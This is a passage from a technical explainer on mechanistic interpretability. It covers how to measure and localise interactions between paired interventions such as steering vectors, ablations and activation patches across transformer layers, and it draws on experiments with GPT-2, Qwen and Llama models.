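The final normalization was harder to remove than the others. Without it, a model that already ranks the right token first can reduce its loss just by making its final vector longer, so training tends to scale up the logits. Kanavalau and colleagues countered this with a penalty that keeps the vector's length near a fixed target.

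These versions would allow a direct control for the four-run experiment. If an interaction in the logit difference survives in the model with no normalization, normalization isn't needed to produce it. If the interaction appears when only the final normalization remains and disappears when that is removed too, the final division is the most likely cause. The comparison is imperfect because fine-tuning also changes the rest of the network. An experimenter would need to check that A and B still do the same things in each version, and compare the interaction with the size of the single effects. The published experiments with these models mostly concern loss, speed and attribution, not pairs of interventions.

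*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) removes all 25 LayerNorms from a different GPT-2-sized model, raising its loss by only 0.0087. The model's attention uses sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can set weights to exactly zero. Without the final LayerNorm, each logit is a fixed weighted sum of the final residual stream's coordinates, plus a constant. Any interaction in a logit difference must therefore already exist in the final residual stream, and this holds without freezing anything. Because the logits are linear in those coordinates, we can also calculate exactly how far the coordinates can move before the model's choice between two tokens might change.

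Removing normalization also showed that GPT-2 uses it. Baroni and colleagues examined three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP of GPT-2 medium. These neurons have large output weights but affect all logits about equally, so they can't directly favour one token. They can lengthen the final vector, and normalization then shrinks every logit difference, making the model less confident. Ablating them increased the original model's loss but had no effect in the version without normalization. That version was also more confident overall than the original.

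An interaction in the output stage can be something the network learned, rather than a side effect of pushing the network too hard. If A activates a confidence neuron, the final normalization divides by a larger number, which weakens B's effect. But a confidence neuron can't determine on its own whether the network chooses charging or delivery, because the division weakens both drives by the same factor.

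The rest of the network remains nonlinear after normalization is removed. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of activation patching without running every patch. Researchers had thought LayerNorm caused many of the method's errors. On 480 John-and-Mary prompts, the estimates were no more accurate in the model without LayerNorm, which suggests that most of the errors come from the nonlinear operations in attention and the MLPs.

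## How is interaction measured at each layer?

If an interaction remains when the final normalization's scale is frozen, it must already exist in the final residual stream. To find where it entered, an experimenter can make the four-run comparison on each layer's activations instead of on the network's output.

### Four runs on one text

The network makes the usual four runs, all on the same fixed text. In each run, the experimenter saves the residual stream twice per layer, once after the attention heads have written to it and once after the MLP has. Write h00, h10, h01 and h11 for the vectors saved at one point in the stack and one token position. Then

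interaction vector = h11 − h10 − h01 + h00.

This is the difference between the activation in the double run and its additive forecast, h10 + h01 − h00. Two numbers summarize it. The first is its size relative to the single effects:

relative size = length of interaction vector ÷ (length of h10 − h00 + length of h01 − h00).

In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) applied the same ratio to logit differences, ablating one attention head and one MLP in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on prompts like the John-and-Mary one. For the three pairs of names where the test applied, the ratio was 0.066, 0.124 and 0.327.

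The second number is the interaction vector's projection on the logit-difference direction. With the final scale frozen, the logit difference is a constant plus a weighted sum of the final vector's coordinates, and those weights define the direction. The projection is how much the interaction vector would add to the logit difference if it reached the output unchanged. At the last layer, it equals the frozen-scale interaction from the accounting procedure. At earlier layers, the projection is provisional because later layers can amplify the interaction vector, cancel it or rotate it toward the logit-difference direction. Removing the vector partway through a run is a separate test of its effect.

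Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so the change in the interaction vector between the saved points before and after a block is the interaction in that block's output. Suppose both of the delivery robot's interventions enter at layer 10 and the gate is in layer 14. The projection is 0 through layer 13 and −1.5 from layer 14 on in the gating robot, and 0 at every layer in the output-stage robot.

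The forecast has to come from the runs with a single intervention, measured again at each layer. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) tracked the effects of single steering vectors through Qwen2.5-Math-7B by subtracting the unsteered activations from the steered ones at every later layer. One layer after the injection, the shifts on different tokens were closely aligned, with an average cosine similarity to the mean shift of at least 0.8. The similarity fell in the following layers but stayed above 0.3, then rose again near the end. The sum of the injected vectors therefore can't serve as the forecast at later layers. It is also safer to compute the interaction vector's length on each prompt before averaging, since vectors that point in different directions on different prompts can cancel.

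Another shortcut is to forecast the joint result by subtracting each component's contribution in the normal run while holding everything else fixed, but this can understate the interaction. Khemais compared this forecast with one based on separate ablation runs, using 18 sets of components in small four-layer transformers, where each set spanned several layers. The joint result differed from the ablation forecast by a median of 0.59 logits, and from the subtraction forecast by a median of 0.30. The subtraction forecast also gets the effects of removing single components wrong, and these errors often partly cancelled the interaction.

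### Why the text must be fixed

If the model writes its own text, the words it has already produced can carry an interaction back to the lowest layers, as they could have in the trait-steering experiments. Sinii and colleagues found an intervention that works through the text. They used reinforcement learning to train a steering vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where no later layer can process it. The vector improved the model's mathematics, mainly by making it more likely to begin its answer with "To". Most of the benefit came from the model reading that first word, since adding "To" to the prompts without the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the vector's gain.

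Fixing the text removes this route, but the experimenter has to choose a text. The unsteered model's response is an obvious candidate, though a model under both interventions might never have produced it. One solution is to generate a response under each of the four conditions and run all four conditions on each response. If the layerwise results agree across the responses, the choice of text isn't responsible for them.

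*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa et al., 2026) reports a factorial experiment that varied the output format, persona and urgency in prompts to five OpenAI models and tested the resulting code on the same 164 problems in every condition. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini's solve rate was 12.2 percentage points lower than the separate effects predicted. This is good evidence of an interaction, but the interaction can't be traced to a layer. The models wrote different code in each condition, and the prompts had different lengths, so even with access to the activations there would be no matching token positions to compare.

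### What is zero by construction

Whatever the network has learned, the interaction vector is zero at every layer before the later intervention. Suppose A acts at layer 10 and B at layer 20. Below layer 20, the double run is identical to the run with A alone, and the run with B alone is identical to the baseline, so the four terms cancel. Khemais makes the same point about ablations, that an earlier one can change a later component's input but not the reverse. In two of the three Qwen measurements, the MLP was in layer 22 or 23 and the head was in layer 25. The interaction vector must therefore have been zero through layer 24, which rules out most of the network without saving any activations.

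The same reasoning applies to positions in the text. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so if A acts on the fifth token and B on the eighth, A and B don't interact at the first seven.

Adding a vector b at the later site doesn't create an interaction there either, because b appears in both h11 and h01, which have opposite signs in the formula, so it cancels. Adding two vectors at the same site also gives exactly zero interaction at that site. Overwriting an activation can give a nonzero interaction, as the table shows.

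| Interventions | Last point where the interaction must be zero | First point where it can appear |
|---|---|---|
| Two vectors added at one site | That site | The next nonlinear operation |
| Vectors added at layers 10 and 20 | The layer-20 site, after the addition | The next nonlinear operation |
| Two heads ablated in one layer | The sum of that layer's heads | That layer's MLP |
| A head and the MLP ablated in one layer | The sum of that layer's heads | The MLP's own output |
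| Components ablated in layers 10 and 20 | Just before the layer-20 component | The layer-20 component's output |

The fourth row shows an interaction within one layer. The MLP reads the residual stream after the heads have written to it, so ablating a head also changes the MLP's output. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) writes this change as g(r − η) − g(r), where r is the vector that the MLP normally receives, η is what the head's ablation removes from it, and g is the normalization followed by the MLP. Ablating the whole MLP too prevents this change, so the interaction vector is exactly the negative of that change.

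In the last row, likewise, ablating the layer-20 component removes whatever part of A's effect passed through it. The resulting interaction is real, but it may show only that one component feeds another. Its sign can help distinguish this from redundancy. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated pairs of early MLPs in GPT-2 small on a task where the model must complete a range of years with a later year. If the MLPs formed a simple chain, ablating one would make the others matter less. This was true of MLP 0 paired with MLP 1, 2 or 3, and of MLP 1 paired with MLP 3. But MLP 2 mattered more when MLP 1 or MLP 3 was ablated, which suggests that their functions overlap.

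This procedure can't analyse two patches that overwrite the same activation. Suppose the activation is normally 1, patch A sets it to 4 and patch B sets it to 6. The double run can contain only one of these values. If B is applied second, the formula gives 6 − 4 − 6 + 1 = −3, which is A's effect with the sign reversed. If A is applied second, it gives 4 − 4 − 6 + 1 = −5, which is B's effect with the sign reversed. These numbers depend on the order of the patches and don't measure anything about the network. The experimenter could instead add the two changes, 3 and 5, to get an activation of 9 in the double run. The interaction at that site is then zero and the procedure works, although the network may never produce a 9 on its own.

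### Why the first nonzero layer is often trivial

After two vectors enter the residual stream, almost any nonlinear operation in the next block will make the interaction vector slightly different from zero. The first layer with a nonzero interaction is therefore usually the first one after the later injection, regardless of the network or the pair of vectors. The useful measurements are the interaction's size and effect.

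A single neuron can produce an interaction. Suppose two coordinates of the residual stream are normally 0, and intervention A sets the first to a while intervention B sets the second to b. A neuron writes ReLU(a + b − 1) to a third coordinate, where ReLU is a nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. With a = b = 1, the neuron outputs 0 with neither intervention, 0 with either one alone, and 1 with both, so the interaction is 1.

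The neuron's output doesn't change in the single runs, so dividing the interaction by the single effects on this neuron would mean dividing by zero. On the residual stream, the single effects still include a and b. Each has length 1, so the relative size of the interaction is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5.

Changing the dose, or strength, of the interventions gives very different results:

| Dose (a = b) | Neuron's output: neither, A, B, both | Interaction | Relative size on the stream |
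|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 1, 3 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0, 9, 9, 19 | 1 | 0.04 |

Testing only a dose of 0.5 would miss the interaction, and testing only a dose of 10 might make it look negligible. Smooth operations, such as multiplication, behave differently. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) describes a toy model that multiplies two signals, in which interventions of size δ₁ and δ₂ produce an interaction of δ₁ × δ₂. Doubling both doses quadruples this interaction, while at small doses each intervention's separate effect only about doubles.

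### Doses and controls

The experiment therefore needs to test the two interventions at several strengths, in every combination. Five strengths of each, including zero, require 25 runs per prompt and give 16 four-run comparisons, because the comparisons share the baseline and single-intervention runs. The strengths should include some at which each intervention alone has its intended effect and the model still works normally.

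A grid also allows interaction to be tested by prediction. *Structure is not mechanism* (2026) ablated parts of the gated MLPs in DNABERT-2, a model trained on DNA sequences. At each strength, it fitted one model with only additive effects and another that also had a term for each pair, then compared their predictions on 20 held-out combinations. The largest pair term was for the same two parts that a direct joint ablation had already identified. Fully ablating those parts one at a time had raised the loss by only 0.0218 and 0.0064, so selecting components by their individual effects could easily have missed the pair.

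The most basic control replaces B with random vectors of the same length. Zeng and colleagues' steering audit lacked this control. The random vectors should also match B's angle to A, because that angle affects the combined vector's length. Destructive pairs in the audit had an average cosine similarity of 0.24. Two vectors of length 10 with that similarity add up to one of length 15.7, whereas two random vectors of length 10, which are nearly perpendicular in a large network, add up to one of about 14.1.

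Overlapping vectors also make it unclear whether B interacts with A or just adds more of A. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) had this problem with steering vectors for three aspects of empathy. From each vector, it subtracted the part that the other two could account for, then rescaled the remainder to the original length so that a shorter vector couldn't explain a change in effect. Before rescaling, the remainders were 86% to 95% as long as the original vectors.

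Random directions are a weak control because later layers may barely respond to them. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that affected its answers to questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the correct answer's lead over the alternative by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. However, replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other capital-city questions also changed almost nothing. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model relied on, with no sign of information about the particular city.

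A double intervention needs a similarly demanding control, such as a second intervention that has a real effect on the model but should be unrelated to A. For the delivery robot, this could be a vector that changes its speed, because a gate specific to the delivery drive would not respond to that vector.

Some ablation studies compare the effect of ablating heads together with the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues found that ablating the 11 primary and backup name-mover heads together changed the logit difference by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 expected from their separate effects. Ablating a random set of the same size had a roughly additive effect, so the number of heads ablated doesn't explain the excess by itself. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports ablations of all 15 pairs among six heads in a particle-physics classifier. Ablating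 one pair in the first layer reduced the logit difference by 0.73 instead of the expected 2.24, while the effects were approximately additive for pairs that combined a first-layer head with one from the second layer's main cluster.

The distance between the injection sites may also matter. *Emotion Is Not External Knowledge* (2026) combined two ways of modifying attention heads and found that their gains added well when the two sets of heads were in nearby layers but not when they were far apart. In LLaMA3, reducing the average distance from 8.6 layers to 0.3 raised the combined gain to 108% of the sum of the separate gains. However, moving an intervention meant choosing different heads, which may explain part of the difference. An experimenter who varies the distance should check that each intervention still has the same effect alone.

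Another useful check is to run the whole procedure on a system with a known answer, such as a small network containing the ReLU neuron above. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) used a planted system to separate three failures that can look alike in a real model: a model of the effects that can't represent the interaction, too few measurements, and a feature that correlates with the result without causing it.

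### Noise and sample size

The interaction vector is a small difference between large numbers, so rounding errors can be a serious problem. If the four runs have independent errors of similar size, the error in the interaction is typically twice the error in one run. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart.

Yavuz measured this noise in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters by repeating interventions with a different batch size and without reusing stored computations. The largest discrepancies ranged from 0.125 to 0.500 logits across the models. A pair of neurons counted as interacting only if its departure from additivity exceeded both three times this noise floor and 5% of the whole group's effect. With a floor of 0.5 logits, any interaction below 1.5 logits would go undetected.

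Only 22 of 2,112 pairs passed this test. But when Yavuz changed larger subsets of the same 12-neuron groups, the combined effect was on average about a fifth smaller than the sum of the single-neuron effects. Many interactions too small to detect in pairs may have added up, so a result below the noise floor isn't evidence of additivity.

The interaction must be zero below B's injection site, so those layers can be used to check the measurement. There, h11 should equal h10 and h01 should equal h00. If they don't, the cause is either numerical noise or a bug. Noise can grow in later layers, though, so repeated runs are still necessary.

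Confidence intervals should be computed by resampling whole prompts rather than individual tokens. A 200-token prompt doesn't provide 200 independent measurements, because its tokens share a subject, a style and the same earlier words. The experimenter should draw prompts at random with replacement, keep all the runs on each prompt together, and recompute the layerwise curve for each resample.

### Choosing an onset layer

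An onset rule reduces the curve to a single layer, and the experimenter should choose the rule before seeing the results. Otherwise, they can easily pick the threshold that puts the onset at the most interesting layer. If the rule proves unusable, the experimenter should report how it was changed. Yavuz, for example, first planned to count a subset of neurons as effective if it removed half of the correct answer's lead. None of the 4,096 subsets did, so Yavuz used a different threshold in the final analysis and listed the change in the paper.

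One reasonable rule is to place the onset at the first saved point where the relative size exceeds 10% and the interaction exceeds both the noise floor and the controls, provided all of these conditions still hold at every later point. The comparison with controls is essential because a length can't be negative, so even pure noise has a positive average length.

The last condition matters because interactions can fade. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small six-layer transformers on artificial sequences. Their two factors were properties of the input rather than interventions. One was which of three hidden rules had generated the sequence, and the other was which token came last. At each layer, they calculated the average activation for each combination of rule and token, then measured how much of the variance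 between these averages came from the interaction. In the dice model, each rule was a biased die, so the last roll did not affect the next. In the Markov model, each rule set the probabilities of the next token based on the current one, so the network had to combine rule and token to predict well.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice model | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
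| Markov model | <0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 42.0% | 51.2% |

In the Markov model, a threshold of 1% puts the onset at layer 2, 10% at layer 3, 30% at layer 4 and 50% at layer 5. In the dice model, a 1% threshold also gives layer 2 if any crossing counts as the onset, although the interaction is small and has mostly faded by the end. These percentages are shares of variance, so they can't be compared directly with the relative size defined above. In the ReLU example with a dose of 1, a relative size of 50% corresponds to a variance share of 9%.

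The onset layer also depends on the dose. Suppose the relative size of the interaction in four successive layers is 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%, and the threshold is 10%. The onset is then at the fourth layer. For small doses and smooth operations, doubling both doses roughly doubles these figures, which moves the onset to the third layer. With operations that have a hard cut-off, such as ReLU, larger doses can move the onset earlier or later. An onset layer therefore means little without its dose and threshold, and one that stays the same across a range of both is much stronger evidence of where the interaction begins.

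Even a stable onset doesn't show what the interaction is for. When Yan and colleagues added the Markov model's own output logits to their analysis, these accounted for essentially all of the late-layer interaction. They concluded that it was part of computing the next-token prediction rather than a genuine interaction between rule and token. That distinction seems too sharp, because the correct prediction depends on the combination of rule and token, so the network has to combine them somewhere.

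## Which layer's interaction reaches the output?

An interaction vector can be large at some layer and have no effect on the output, because later layers may not respond to its direction. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such directions the behavioural null-space in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Adding one of these directions to an activation leaves the result of all later computation unchanged.

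Nonlinear networks also produce interactions that their task doesn't require. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on an artificial language in which a word and its grammatical class had purely additive effects on the next token's logits. Networks with ReLU neurons still often formed representations specific to particular combinations of word and class. In the widest networks, this interaction typically made up only about 0.6% of the measured structure, but it was distinguishable from zero in 45% of runs, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

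In six pretrained language models, the same measure rose from under 1% at the bottom layer to between 5% and 24% at the top layer. A simple classifier could use the interaction to distinguish a word's noun uses from its verb uses with up to 94% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But Houghton and colleagues didn't test whether changing the interaction changes the output, so their results don't show whether the models use it.

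### Replacing an activation with its forecast

To find out whether an interaction vector matters, an experimenter can remove it partway through the double run. Just after layer L, they replace the residual stream h11 with its additive forecast, h10 + h01 − h00, at every token position. The later layers then run normally, along with any intervention that acts above L. If Y*(L) is the resulting output, then

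remaining interaction = Y*(L) − Y10 − Y01 + Y00.

After the replacement, the two interventions' effects on the activations at L add exactly, so any interaction left in the output must arise after L. The test follows from the definitions of the interaction and the additive forecast, but no published study seems to have used it in this form.

The replacement has to cover every position because attention heads in later layers can bring in information from earlier tokens. If the experimenter edited only the last token, the interaction could still reach the output through the earlier tokens.

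In the gating robot, whose gate is in layer 14, the remaining interaction is −1.5 after a replacement at layer 13 and 0 after one at layer 14. In the output-stage robot, it is −1.5 after a replacement at any layer, because the activations already add and the replacement changes nothing. The replacement also changes nothing at layers below the later intervention, because the interaction vector there is always zero.

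Real results would probably be less tidy. Suppose the total interaction is −1.2 logits, and the remaining interaction is −1.1 after a replacement at layer 14, −0.3 at layer 18 and −0.2 at the last layer. Subtracting each figure from the one before gives the contribution of each part of the network:

| Part of the network | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Up to layer 14 | −1.2 − (−1.1) | −0.1 |
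| Layers 15 to 18 | −1.1 − (−0.3) | −0.8 |
| Layer 19 to the last layer | −0.3 − (−0.2) | −0.1 |
| Output stage | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Two thirds of the interaction arises in layers 15 to 18, even if the interaction vector is longest somewhere else.

These contributions show where an interaction starts but not where it grows. If layer 10 creates a small interaction vector and layer 16 triples its effect on the output, the whole effect counts toward layer 10, because a replacement there removes all of it. The layerwise projection onto the logit-difference direction can show the later growth.

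The remaining interaction can also exceed the total in magnitude. A figure of −1.5 after a replacement at layer 10 would mean that the interaction vector at that layer had been offsetting the rest by 0.3. An interaction vector might also have two parts that cancel, one raising Y by 0.5 and the other lowering it by 0.5. Removing both would leave Y unchanged, even though later layers respond to each. A vector with no net effect on the chosen Y could therefore still affect another output.

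A replacement at the last layer also corrects the accounting procedure when an earlier layer has lengthened the final vector. The additive forecast leaves out the extra length, so the interaction is attributed to the earlier layers instead of the final division.

### What determines the remaining interaction?

Let F be the computation from the residual stream at L to the output. When both interventions act at or below L, the total interaction splits exactly into two parts:

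total = [F(h11) − F(forecast)] + [F(forecast) − F(h10) − F(h01) + F(h00)].

The first bracket is the effect of the interaction vector already present at L. The second is the remaining interaction, and a result from Vaidyanathan and colleagues gives its size. Write a = h10 − h00 and b = h01 − h00 for the two single effects at L. If F is smooth, then

remaining interaction = aᵀ H̄ b,

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of F, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are h00, h10, h01 and the forecast. They proved this for a single component and everything that bypasses it, whose outputs add in the residual stream. The same mathematics applies here because the replacement makes the four activations a parallelogram.

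The remaining interaction therefore depends on the sizes of the two effects and on how sharply the later computation curves between them. It is zero if the later layers are affine over that region, or if they are nonlinear but process a and b separately. Tracr, which compiles programs into transformer weights, produces many networks of the second kind because it gives each variable its own part of the residual stream and each operation uses only the variables it needs. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction larger than 0.00001 between a component and its bypass.

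Khemais derived a related formula for ablations in two layers, which expresses the interaction across layers as a double integral of a mixed second derivative. This decomposition groups the effects by the layers that contain the ablated components. Unlike a series of replacements, it doesn't show which of the layers above those components create the interaction.

### Three months and an answer

The closest published experiment varied words in a prompt instead of applying two interventions. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models prompts about a conference scheduled between two dates, such as January 13 and March 13. The prompt then gave May 13 as the start of a period of the same length and stopped just before the final month, so the correct next token is "July".

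If the three months are A, B and C, the answer is C + (B − A), counting around a cycle of 12. Arora and colleagues ran all 1,728 combinations in ten versions, with different names, dates and words for the event. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B, has 32 layers, numbered from 0. On prompts with three different months, it ranked the right answer first 62.2% of the time and in the top three 85.4% of the time. Three months chosen at random would include the right one 25% of the time.

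At each layer, they divided the last token's activation into eight terms with a method called functional ANOVA (analysis of variance):

activation = μ + h_A + h_B + h_C + h_AB + h_BC + h_CA + h_ABC.

Here μ is the average over all combinations. h_A is the average over prompts with a particular first month, minus μ. h_AB is the average over prompts with a particular A and B, minus μ, h_A and h_B. The three-way term, h_ABC, is what remains after subtracting the other seven terms, so the sum is always exact.

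Functional ANOVA extends the four-run comparison to factors with many values. When each of the two factors is either off or on, the ANOVA interaction term h_AB in the double run is exactly a quarter of the interaction vector. Subtracting each run's h_AB from its activations, or subtracting the whole interaction vector from the double run alone, makes the two factors' effects additive.

The decomposition also separates the steps of the calculation. The first month alone gives no information about the gap B − A, so the gap can't appear in any term simpler than h_AB. Any two of the months are compatible with all 12 answers, so a representation of the answer can appear only in h_ABC.

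Arora and colleagues then edited the last token's activation at one layer at a time. In ablation, they subtracted one interaction term. In replacement, which differs from the additive-forecast test, they kept only the mean and one interaction term. The table shows the effects on top-three accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Term | Effect of removing it | Effect of keeping only it and the mean |
|---|---|---|
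| A–B | Largest loss around layers 15 to 17 | Accuracy holds until about layer 17, then drops sharply |
| B–C or C–A | Little change at any layer | Accuracy drops sharply around layers 14 to 15 |
| Three-way | Sharp loss after layer 17 | No better than the mean alone before layer 17, but above the unmodified model afterwards |

The model apparently computes the gap first and then combines it with the third month. Arora and colleagues tested this order more directly by removing the A–B term at layer 15 and measuring the three-way term in the later layers. The three-way term normally grows sharply around layer 18, but after the removal it didn't, and it stayed much smaller than usual through the final layer. The three-way interaction therefore depends on the earlier A–B interaction.

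Keeping only the mean and the three-way term in the later layers raised accuracy above 85.4%, which the researchers hadn't expected. They suggest that the other interaction terms may interfere with the final calculation.

### Organized but inert

The B–C and C–A terms were arranged very neatly by the difference between months. To measure this dependence, Arora and colleagues effectively averaged the vectors that shared the same difference, then calculated what fraction of their squared length remained. The result is 1 if a term depends only on the difference, and about 0.09 for a random pair term. All three pair terms scored far above chance, but only the A–B term mattered much for the answer.

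Prompts that mention months without requiring the calculation produced a similar arrangement. One asked only for the month after C, and another listed three talks and asked for the date of the second. In these prompts, the pair terms were small and the three-way term was close to zero. The pair terms were still strongly organized by the differences, so the arrangement may come simply from months appearing together.

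The inert terms were also shorter, which weakens the comparison because removing a shorter vector would usually do less damage. The paper lists average lengths at layer 15 for one version of the prompt. Excluding pairs of identical months, the averages are about 3.3 for the A–B term, 1.2 for B–C and 1.7 for C–A. A stronger test would remove vectors of equal length.

Steering provides better evidence that the model uses the arrangement itself. Arora and colleagues averaged the A–B vectors for each gap, subtracted the average for the current gap and added the one for a different gap. Lengthening the gap by four months should move the answer four months later. A random disturbance could lower accuracy, but it wouldn't reliably favour the new answer. The edits raised the new answer's score most at layers 15 to 17. Vectors for the answer, taken from the three-way term, became effective from layer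 18.

Replacing the A–B term with its counterpart from prompts about hours of the day restored much of the accuracy lost by removing it. So at least part of the term represents a gap that isn't specific to months.

The same order appeared in all seven models tested, which came from four families and had 3 to 24 billion parameters. The change was more gradual in the Gemma models. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern on tasks with months, days and clock times. Edits based on the input had larger effects in earlier layers, and edits based on the output had larger effects in later ones.

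### From months to interventions

These experiments locate an interaction between words that the model has to combine to answer correctly. The model may not have to combine two steering vectors in this way, and their interaction could arise at other layers or only in the output stage. The month results show that the method can separate useful interactions from inert ones, but we can't use them to predict where two interventions will interact.

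Editing only the last token can also let the model recover what the edit removed. In the early layers, even replacing that token's whole activation with the mean did little damage, because later heads could still collect the months from the month tokens. So if removing a term at layer 10 has little effect, the model may be able to rebuild it later. Arora and colleagues included the mean-only edit to measure this recovery. Replacing the activation at every position with its additive forecast leaves no unedited position to recover from, though later layers may still compensate for the edit.

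A harder problem is that the forecast may be an activation the network never produces. Suppose the normal activations lie on a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin, with the baseline at (−1, 0), A alone at (1, 0) and B alone at (0, 1). The forecast is (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (−1, 0) = (2, 1), which is about 2.24 from the centre. How later layers respond to that point may reveal little about how they process points on the circle.

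Other interventions have the same problem. Grant and colleagues proved that mixing coordinates from two normal activations eventually produces abnormal ones for almost any shape of the normal region. They also found abnormal activations with three common methods, including adding the average difference between two conditions. Some of these changes are harmless because they lie in the null-space. Others activate hidden pathways (computations the network doesn't use on normal inputs), which can produce the expected output for the wrong reason.

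Measuring how far the forecast lies from normal activations isn't a reliable check. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions depended on those pathways. They tested whether distance at the edited layer could pick out the successful interventions that worked through a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The successes that used a planted pathway were, if anything, closer to normal activations than the genuine ones.

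Liu and Chen had more success with a check on the later layers. They limited each later neuron to the range it covers in normal runs with the same output, and measured how much of the model's preference for its answer disappeared. The check scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when a hidden pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. In the three larger models, it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 when every neuron stayed within its range but their combination was abnormal.

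An experimenter could adapt this check by limiting each neuron above L to the range it covers in the four original runs, across many prompts. If the remaining interaction then changes a lot, the forecast has probably triggered activity that doesn't occur in the original runs. As another precaution, the experimenter could remove the interaction vector in steps, starting with a tenth of it, because small edits stay closer to an activation the network produced. Subtracting random vectors of the same length provides a control here too.

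The risk seems to vary between models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one optimized intervention on a grammar task. They had deliberately kept that intervention away from the directions that normally carry the answer.

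## What does causal mediation analysis add?

Replacing the residual stream with its additive forecast traces an interaction to a range of layers. Each layer contains an MLP and many attention heads, so the experimenter may also want to know which components are involved. Causal mediation analysis, a set of methods from statistics and epidemiology, measures how much of a cause's effect passes through a chosen intermediate variable, called the mediator. In an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a drug taken for a disease gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The aspirin is the mediator for part of the drug's effect on the disease, and the rest of the effect is direct.

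Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), with neurons and attention heads as the mediators. For one prompt, "The nurse said that", the ratio of the probability of "he" as the next word to that of "she" was about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. They then kept the original prompt, set the activation of one neuron or attention head to the value it would have had with "man", and measured how much the ratio changed.

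### Two effects of one component

Take a clean prompt a, a corrupted prompt a′ and a component M. Write Y(a, M(a′)) for the output on the clean prompt when the experimenter overwrites M's activation with its value from the corrupted prompt. Vaidyanathan and colleagues define three effects, each averaged over many prompt pairs:

total effect (TE) = Y(a) − Y(a′);

natural indirect effect (NIE) = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′));

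pure indirect effect (PIE) = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′).

Noising estimates the NIE by running the clean prompt and patching in M's corrupted activation. Denoising estimates the PIE by running the corrupted prompt and patching in M's clean activation. Both change the same component between the same two values, but the rest of the network is in a different state. Information can still get past M, through the residual stream and through the other heads in M's layer. This bypass carries the clean prompt during noising and the corrupted prompt during denoising. Subtracting one effect from the other gives

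NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′) = INT,

so NIE = PIE + INT. INT is the four-run interaction between M and its bypass, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline. The bypass also has an effect of its own, the pure direct effect (PDE), which is Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′). The total effect is PIE + PDE + INT.

Two simple cases show how much the results of noising and denoising can differ. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* recounts Pearl and Mackenzie's example of a drug that activates a protein and then needs that protein to attack the disease. Neither works without the other. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite case, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and either rock alone would break it. In the table, M is the protein or Suzy's throw, and 1 means the patient recovers or the bottle breaks.

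| Case | Neither | M only | Bypass only | Both | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug and protein | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Two rocks | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The NIE measures whether M is necessary, given everything else, and the PIE measures whether M is sufficient on its own. Papers use different names for these quantities. Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the quantity called PIE here. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls the PIE the pure natural indirect effect and the NIE the total natural indirect effect.

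### The indirect-object task

The John-and-Mary task is called indirect object identification. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues gave GPT-2 small many versions of the prompt, built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model can find the answer by listing the names in the prompt, discarding the one that appears twice and producing the other. Over 100,000 examples, it gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56 logits.

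Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 heads of the circuit into seven groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues then measured every head on 1,000 prompt pairs. The corrupted prompt in each pair had three unrelated names, so no name was repeated. The table gives the range of averages in each group, in logits.

| Group (heads) | What the heads do | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
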